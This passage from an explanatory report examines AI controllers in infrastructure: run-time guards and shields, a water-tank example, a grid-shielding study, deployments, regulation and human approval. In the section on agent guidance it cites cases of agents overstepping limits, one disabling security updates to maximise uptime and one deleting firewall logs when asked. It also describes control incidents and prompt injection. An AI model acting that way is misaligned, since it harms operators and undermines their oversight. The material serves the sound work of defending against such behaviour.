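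The objection is strong for a laboratory, where people disagree about which experiments are dangerous, but weaker for a water tank, where the requirement that the water stay below the rim is easy to write down and hardly controversial. But a waterworks must also supply enough clean water at a tolerable pressure, and a certificate that the tank won't overflow doesn't cover those requirements.

### A guard between the controller and the plant

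A run-time guard is a small, separately checked program that blocks or replaces a controller's unsafe commands. The guard is simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it, and those proofs hold however the controller behaves, even if an attacker has taken it over.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method) in the 1990s. It lets a complex controller run the plant most of the time, but a monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller before the plant reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

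Shielding checks commands one at a time. The shield uses a model of the plant to determine which commands are safe in the plant's current state, lets those through and replaces any other with a safe command. The complex controller remains in control throughout.

A barrier function restricts commands gradually as the plant approaches a limit. For a tank 10 metres high, the guard might enforce

*allowed rise per minute* = 0.1 × (10 − *level*)

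with both sides in metres. At a level of 5 metres, the water may rise by 0.5 metres a minute, but at 9 metres by only 0.1. The level can then approach the rim but never pass it. This version needs a valve that can close partway and respond almost immediately. If the valve is slow, the guard has to allow for the water that will enter before it responds.

### A guard for a water tank

Suppose that this 10-metre tank has a valve that is either open or closed, that the level can rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute, and that no water flows out. One control cycle plus the time the valve takes to close is 3 minutes. During those minutes, the level can rise by another 1.5 metres, so the guard must start closing the valve at

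10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 metres

and keep it closed above that level, whatever the learned controller commands. The 3 minutes include a full cycle because the level may reach 8.5 metres just after the guard has taken a reading. A proof of the guard is short. If the last reading was below 8.5 metres, the next one comes soon enough for the valve to close before the water reaches the rim. If it was 8.5 or above, the valve is already closing.

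Now suppose the sensor reads 1 metre low. When it shows 8.5 metres, the true level is 9.5. The valve closes as designed, but the water would rise to 11 metres if the walls were high enough, so the tank overflows. The guard's logic and proof are still correct, but the proof assumes an accurate sensor. The table shows how high the water would reach when this or another assumption fails, for the original guard and for a more cautious one that closes the valve at 7.5 metres.

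| What happens | Guard at 8.5 m | Guard at 7.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 10.0 m | 9.0 m |
| The sensor reads 1 m low | 11.0 m | 10.0 m |
| The cycle and closure take 5 minutes | 11.0 m | 10.0 m |
| The level rises by 0.7 m a minute | 10.6 m | 9.6 m |
| The sensor reads 1 m low and closure takes 5 minutes | 12.0 m | 11.0 m |

The cautious guard still works under any one of these failures, but not under the combination in the last row. Neither guard helps if the valve jams open. The cautious guard also leaves a metre of storage unused every day to protect against faults that may be rare.

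Adding a second sensor sacrifices less storage capacity. If the guard always uses the higher of two readings, both sensors must read too low before the tank is in danger. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the arithmetic behind such redundancy. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at a given moment, and their faults are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But the faults may not be independent, because the same technician may have calibrated both sensors against the same faulty gauge, or an intruder may be able to alter both readings on one network. For the same reason, the guard should run on its own hardware, where neither the AI controller nor anyone who has taken it over can change the guard's program. Attackers do target separate safety systems, however, as they did with the Triton malware.

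### What a guard costs

Controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) need a guard both during and after training if they train on real equipment. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes hard safety, which requires the plant to stay within its limits at every step, from statistical safety, which requires this only on average. Industrial processes typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard methods for learning under constraints mostly offer statistical safety, and only after training. The tank's level could average 6 metres even if the tank overflowed every month.

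*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learned controller trained with a guard eventually becomes as good as any safe controller can be, provided that the guard prevents every violation and is otherwise as permissive as possible. Researchers have commonly assumed that a strict guard makes the controller worse by interfering with exploration. In the tank example, the guard at 8.5 metres meets both conditions, while the one at 7.5 metres is stricter than necessary when all the equipment works. The proof assumes that the plant's behaviour does not change over time, but real plants wear out and are modified. The paper also cites earlier findings that a controller trained without knowledge of the guard may keep attempting unsafe actions, which could leave the guard running the plant for much of the day.

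Some developers therefore train the guard too. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a guard that loses points in proportion to the square of any change it makes to the controller's command, and gains a bonus for leaving a command almost unchanged. It also loses points if the system seriously violates its limits. Such a guard could interfere less than a handwritten one, but its owners would again have to prove how a trained network behaves, which is realistic only if the guard is small.

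Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested controllers guarded by a safety shield on simulated power grids. At each step, the controller could disconnect a line or do nothing. The shield simulated the next step and blocked any action that would load a line above 98 per cent of its thermal limit. Each run lasted 200 steps unless the grid collapsed first. The table gives average results on a small grid. A peak loading of 1 means a line is at its thermal limit.

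| Conditions | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Learned, no guard | 164 | 0.92 |
| Normal | Learned, with guard | 188 | 0.89 |
| Normal | Random safe actions | 102 | 0.96 |
| A line fails | Learned, no guard | 50 | 1.21 |
| A line fails | Learned, with guard | 158 | 1.14 |
| A line fails | Two-level learned controller, with guard | 200 | 0.85 |

The guard apparently did not reduce performance under normal conditions. The guarded controller ran longer and scored about 2,400 points on the simulator's own measure, compared with 1,800 without the guard. After a line failure, the guard roughly tripled the time before collapse.

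But the shield did not keep the grid within its limits. Malik describes safety as a property that the shield enforces at every step, yet the average peak loading was 14 per cent above the limit. This is probably because the shield replaced a vetoed action with doing nothing. Closing the inlet always stops a tank from filling, but doing nothing on a grid that has just lost a line may leave the remaining lines overloaded. A shield can only choose among the available actions, and sometimes none of them is safe. The two-level controller did much better while averaging only one veto every four runs, so most of its success came from choosing better actions rather than from the shield.

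On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps. The version that relied mainly on the shield had a slightly higher peak loading than the unguarded controller, 0.91 compared with 0.88, and the shield vetoed about 19 actions per run. The paper describes the controller behind that shield as learned in one place and random in another, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shield caused the higher loading.

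The study is weak evidence in other ways. It has one author, uses 20 or 30 simulated runs for most results, and still contains an instruction to replace its placeholder charts. It doesn't report financial costs or lost energy. The shield used the simulator itself as its model of the grid, an advantage no real operator has. It also checked only one step ahead, so it could miss an overload that built up slowly.

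### Limits that no command can override

Many plants contain devices that work without software, so an intruder on the network cannot reprogram them. A spring holds a relief valve closed until the pressure pushes it open. A mechanical interlock can prevent two valves from being opened at once, for example by requiring the same metal key for both. An overflow pipe near the top of a tank carries water away before it reaches the rim.

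For the invented tank, an overflow pipe at 9.5 metres would work even if the sensor, the guard and the valve all failed. If the tank's floor covers 20 square metres, water rising 0.5 metres a minute adds 10 cubic metres a minute, so the pipe must carry at least that much. It must also stay clear and drain somewhere harmless, which is simple to arrange for clean water but much harder for a toxic liquid.

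Physical changes can also make a guard's assumptions true. The tank's guard is designed on the assumption that the water never rises faster than 0.5 metres a minute, and a narrow section of inlet pipe can ensure this. If the pipe is narrow enough to halve that rate, the guard doesn't need to close the valve until the water reaches 9.25 metres, but the tank takes twice as long to fill. Such changes can conflict with one another. A slow-closing valve protects the pipes from the pressure surge that follows a sudden stop, but it adds to the 3 minutes in the guard's calculation.

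Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers wrecked a generator in the Aurora test, has turned this way of thinking into a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A team starts with the few events that would harm an organisation most, and identifies the equipment and information each event depends on. It then works out how an attacker who already had access could cause the event, and changes the plant to prevent it or reduce the damage. The team can do this without finding every flaw in the software or explaining a learned controller, but it has to think of the event first, and engineers might overlook an unfamiliar one, such as the combination of level and temperature in PLCBench.

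Physical devices have their own faults. A relief valve that nobody has tested for ten years may have corroded shut, and maintenance staff sometimes disable an interlock that gets in their way. Most devices also protect against only one simple danger, such as excess pressure. Protection against an Aurora-style attack usually needs electronics, because it requires comparing a generator's timing with that of the grid.

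An attacker can also do harm without passing any limit. Someone who controlled the AI system could repeatedly fill the tank to 8.5 metres, so that the guard kept closing the valve and staff eventually switched it off as a nuisance. They could also keep the inlet closed until the town ran out of water, and a guard against overflow would not block any of these commands. Engineers can add a low-level limit that opens the inlet, but no guard or relief valve can supply water when there is none. For such cases, the works needs people who can disconnect the AI controller and operate the valves by hand, as staff did in Aliquippa.

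## AI in infrastructure today and the rules that apply

As of late 2026, most AI systems in infrastructure produce forecasts or advice. A few directly control valves or cooling equipment within limits that engineers have set, while staff supervise these systems and can switch them off. Public accounts of AI running a water works, power grid or chemical plant without supervision are hard to find. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategy uses a similar scale, from "insight", where software helps a person decide, to "fully autonomous" operation.

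| Authority | Example | Reported benefit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Google's wind-power forecasts, 2019 | About 20% more value from the electricity | The forecast controls no equipment |
| Advice | Google's data-centre cooling, 2016 | 40% less energy for cooling | Operators can ignore the advice |
| Control within limits | Google's data-centre cooling, from 2018 | About 30% less energy for cooling | Older fixed rules take over |
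| Control within limits | A Japanese butadiene plant, from 2022 | 40% less steam | Operators return to the ordinary control system |

The companies that built these systems reported all four benefits themselves.

### From advice to control

DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, first built a model that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators could apply or ignore. In 2018, Google let the software change the settings itself. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety rules. The data centre's own control system checked each command before carrying it out. Energy savings rose from about 12 to 30 per cent over the first nine months. The 40 per cent saving reported for the advisory version comes from a different test, so the two results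 are not directly comparable.

The butadiene plant is in Yokkaichi and belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from the company that supplied the AI, ordinary control software could not manage two of the column's valves when the weather or other conditions changed, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa introduced a reinforcement-learning controller in stages:

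1. The controller learned on a simulated version of the plant.
2. It suggested valve settings, which operators entered into the control system themselves.
3. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it set the valves directly.

A revised version then ran for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). It is now in routine use and keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of the target level. Staff say they can stop the AI at any time and that the plant also has safety instruments.

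During the 35-day trial, operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and one employee called it 100 per cent reliable. This confidence seems to come from good results rather than an explanation of the valve movements. Several years of good results are evidence that the AI is reliable, but mostly under the conditions the plant operated under in those years.

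Electricity grid operators have been more cautious. They routinely use machine-learning forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, but conventional software and trained staff still do most of the real-time control. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot using generative AI to read equipment outage reports, which engineers had been searching by hand. The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions for machine-learning controllers since 2019, but on simulated grids.

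Google's AI predicted the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms 36 hours ahead. The reported 20 per cent gain was relative to making no advance delivery commitments, so it does not show how much better the AI's forecasts were than ordinary ones.

### The nine-agency guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance that sets out four principles for AI in operational technology (OT). Owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff. They should ask whether a task needs AI or whether an established method would do. They should decide who is responsible for the system and test it away from the working plant first. They should also have people oversee the AI and have a way to keep operating without it.

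The agencies sort uses of AI by the levels of the Purdue model. Some modern PLCs already run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or balance loads. Language models typically work at the business levels, on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information.

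Drift is a model's gradual loss of accuracy when a plant starts to produce data unlike the model's training data. For instance, if a water works installed a stronger pump, a model trained on the old one would predict the wrong water levels. The agencies advise owners to set safe operating bounds, watch for drift, update models with new data, and define a threshold at which the plant returns to non-AI control. Because retraining can introduce new faults or poisoned data, an updated controller needs much the same testing as a new one.

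The agencies recommend models that people can interpret, where possible. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether today's explanation tools would be adequate for OT, yet they tell owners that it is "vital" to understand the states in which an AI system can fail. Nobody can currently do this completely for a large model, so the fallback is more important than the explanation.

The guidance recommends that owners limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and that systems push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way in. One-way data flow suits forecasting and advice, but an AI controller hosted in the cloud has to send commands back into the plant. Owners who want both one-way data flow and AI control would need to run the controller on site.

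Owners should also ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator disable it, though all of these steps are voluntary. Some OT devices now include AI features that may need an internet connection, so replacing a broken part could introduce both an AI system and a new route for attackers.

### Later guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions using other software. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Their document mainly concerns office IT and refers readers to the December 2025 guidance for OT.

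In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. A plant's managers could easily give an agent the same goal. In another example, an agent has permission to install updates across a company's computers. Someone without special rights asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The records show a trusted agent acting within its permissions, so staff may not notice the attack for some time.

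The six agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value reversibility above efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on low-risk tasks and human approval in August, after an incident in which an agent acted against its user's intention.

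In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. One of their examples is an agent moving physical equipment without authorisation. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

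If an attacker causes the same movement through prompt injection, it does not count as a control incident, because the agencies treat the action as instructed. Staff who find a valve open would therefore have to know why the agent opened it to classify the event. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs of what the agent did, including commands that other software rejected. They also call for keeping the agent off until tests show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. These practices are voluntary too, and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents.

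### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The EU published that regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

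Much depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission issued draft guidelines on this in May 2026, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be one that its government has designated as a "critical entity". The law firm lists these examples:

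| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | AI that controls fire alarms | AI that predicts network load |
| Gas and water | AI used as a pressure sensor in water monitoring | Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures | Demand forecasts, where other systems handle safety |
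| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic advice that triggers no changes itself |

On this reading, a learned controller that adjusts pumps to save energy could escape the duties if a separate system prevents overflows. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. A pump controller whose failure could flood a street might qualify. The narrower reading may prevail because it is specific to infrastructure, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

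The Act's list of infrastructure sectors does not include chemical production, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would be covered in Europe only if it fell under another part of the Act, such as the rules for AI in regulated products. Because of the exemption for optimisation, owners who add a guard may make the AI less dangerous and also free themselves from the legal duties that apply to it. This is defensible if the guard works, but nobody would then have a reason under the Act to check how the controller behaves.

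Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 stay exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installed a controller in November 2027 and kept it for 15 years without such a change could avoid the duties until 2042. If annual retraining counts as a significant change, the utility could lose the exemption within about a year.

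The Act requires providers of qualifying systems to test them against measures defined in advance, state how accurate they are, and make them resistant to manipulated inputs and poisoned training data. Providers must also keep a technical file and manage risks throughout the system's life. For infrastructure, however, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body.

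### US rules for grids, reactors and water

The main US rules apply whatever technology a plant uses, and regulators did not write them with learned controllers in mind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its cyber security standards require utilities to assess new patches every 35 days and then either install them or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A utility can therefore comply while a flaw remains in its equipment. When a utility changes important systems, it must check that its security controls still work, but it does not have to check whether an AI model's recommendations are good.

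Some of NERC's other standards require more direct evidence. Planners must compare their computer model of the grid with the grid's actual behaviour at least every two years, and owners must test protective relays at fixed intervals. A regulator could likewise require owners to compare an AI controller's predictions with what the plant then did.

At nuclear plants, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly change a reactor's power. Safety equipment must also be qualified by testing, operating experience or analysis. These rules make it hard to use a machine-learning controller that changes reactor power on its own. The best-known AI tool at a US nuclear plant, introduced at Diablo Canyon in California in 2024, searches documents. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to revise its regulations, so the details of these rules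 may change.

Water systems face much lighter requirements. A 2018 federal law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, prepare an emergency plan, and certify every five years that they have done both.

| Rules | Binding? | Evidence about actual behaviour | Documents and processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT and on agents | No | Testing and monitoring recommended | Policies, contracts and inventories |
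| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Tests, stated accuracy, logs | Risk management and technical file |
| NERC cyber security standards | Yes | Checks that security controls survive a change | Patch plans and access records |
| NERC model and relay standards | Yes | Comparison with the real grid, relay tests | Test records |
| US nuclear rules | Yes | Qualification of safety equipment | Quality and cyber security programmes |
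| US water law of 2018 | Yes | None | Risk assessment and emergency plan |

Documents still have some value, because an owner who has to list every AI component may discover one that nobody knew about. But a complete set of policies would not have revealed the overflow bug in the water testbed.

### Direct control or advice only

The case for letting AI control equipment is strongest where people struggle with the task. The Yokkaichi operators had a heavy workload and said they could not operate both valves at once. A utility that cannot recruit enough staff has a similar reason to automate. When AI only gives advice, a person who has to read and enter each suggestion may act after conditions have changed, and some of the possible savings are lost if busy operators do not follow it.

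An attacker gains less control by taking over a system that only advises. Someone who takes over a controller can move the valves within whatever limits the guard enforces, but with a forecast they still have to get an operator or another program to act on it. An advisory system can still cause harm if staff follow its advice automatically.

Direct control can also erode the skills that the fallback requires. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains that automation takes away operators' routine practice but leaves them to deal with its failures, which are the hardest cases. CISA and its partners give the same warning about AI. At Yokkaichi, ordinary software could not manage the two valves, so operators would presumably have to adjust them by hand again if the AI were stopped. Current staff used to do this every day, but new hires may never have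 done it.

Many organisations already find manual operation difficult. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) describes a report by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, that cites the survey. The figure concerns automation in general rather than AI specifically, but it suggests that plans to have staff take over are often optimistic.

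Regular practice would help and need not cost much. If operators at a plant like Yokkaichi ran the valves by hand for one day in 30, and used as much steam that day as before the AI arrived, the average saving would fall from 40 per cent to

40 × 29/30 ≈ 38.7 per cent

The practice day would also reveal whether the manual fallback still worked, at a time when staff could switch the AI back on.

### Can a person approve what they cannot explain?

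Requiring human approval for each action is unworkable for fast decisions, because a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle acts 100 times a second. Even at one suggestion every five minutes, as in Google's data centres, an operator would receive 288 a day. Checking each for four minutes would take more than 19 hours.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions, of which three are harmful. Fifty look strange to the operator, including two of the harmful ones. An operator who rejects everything strange stops those two but also loses 48 good suggestions, which may be the ones that make the AI worth having. Because 96 per cent of the strange suggestions are fine, most operators would probably be approving them all after a few weeks. The third harmful suggestion looks ordinary and gets through either way.

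Experiments support this concern. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, volunteers using it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. They also often followed the aid's wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The volunteers were students rather than trained plant operators, but related studies have found similar errors among professional pilots.

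Explanations do not necessarily solve the problem. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that showing people an AI's explanation made them more likely to accept its recommendation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A fluent explanation from a language model could have the same effect in a control room, especially if it does not describe how the model actually reached its answer.

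An operator can still catch an unexplained error by checking its consequences. Take the 10-metre tank described earlier, where the water can rise by 0.5 metres a minute. If the level is 6 metres and the AI suggests opening the inlet for ten minutes, the water could reach

6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 metres

which is over the rim. The operator can reject the suggestion without knowing why the AI made it. This check still depends on a trustworthy level reading, so CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

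A run-time guard can do this calculation faster and more consistently than a person, so human approval adds little for limits that engineers can write down. Approval is more useful when the operator has information the system lacks, such as that a contractor is working inside a tank or that a pump has sounded wrong since morning. It is least useful where many parts interact, as they did before the Iberian blackout, because nobody can predict the result well enough to check it.

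Approval is therefore most useful for a few slow decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a change to a protection setting or the next day's pumping schedule. The operator could write down the expected result before approving each one. If the plant then behaved differently, staff would have a specific discrepancy to investigate while the decision was still recent, even if neither they nor the AI's supplier could explain the AI's suggestion.
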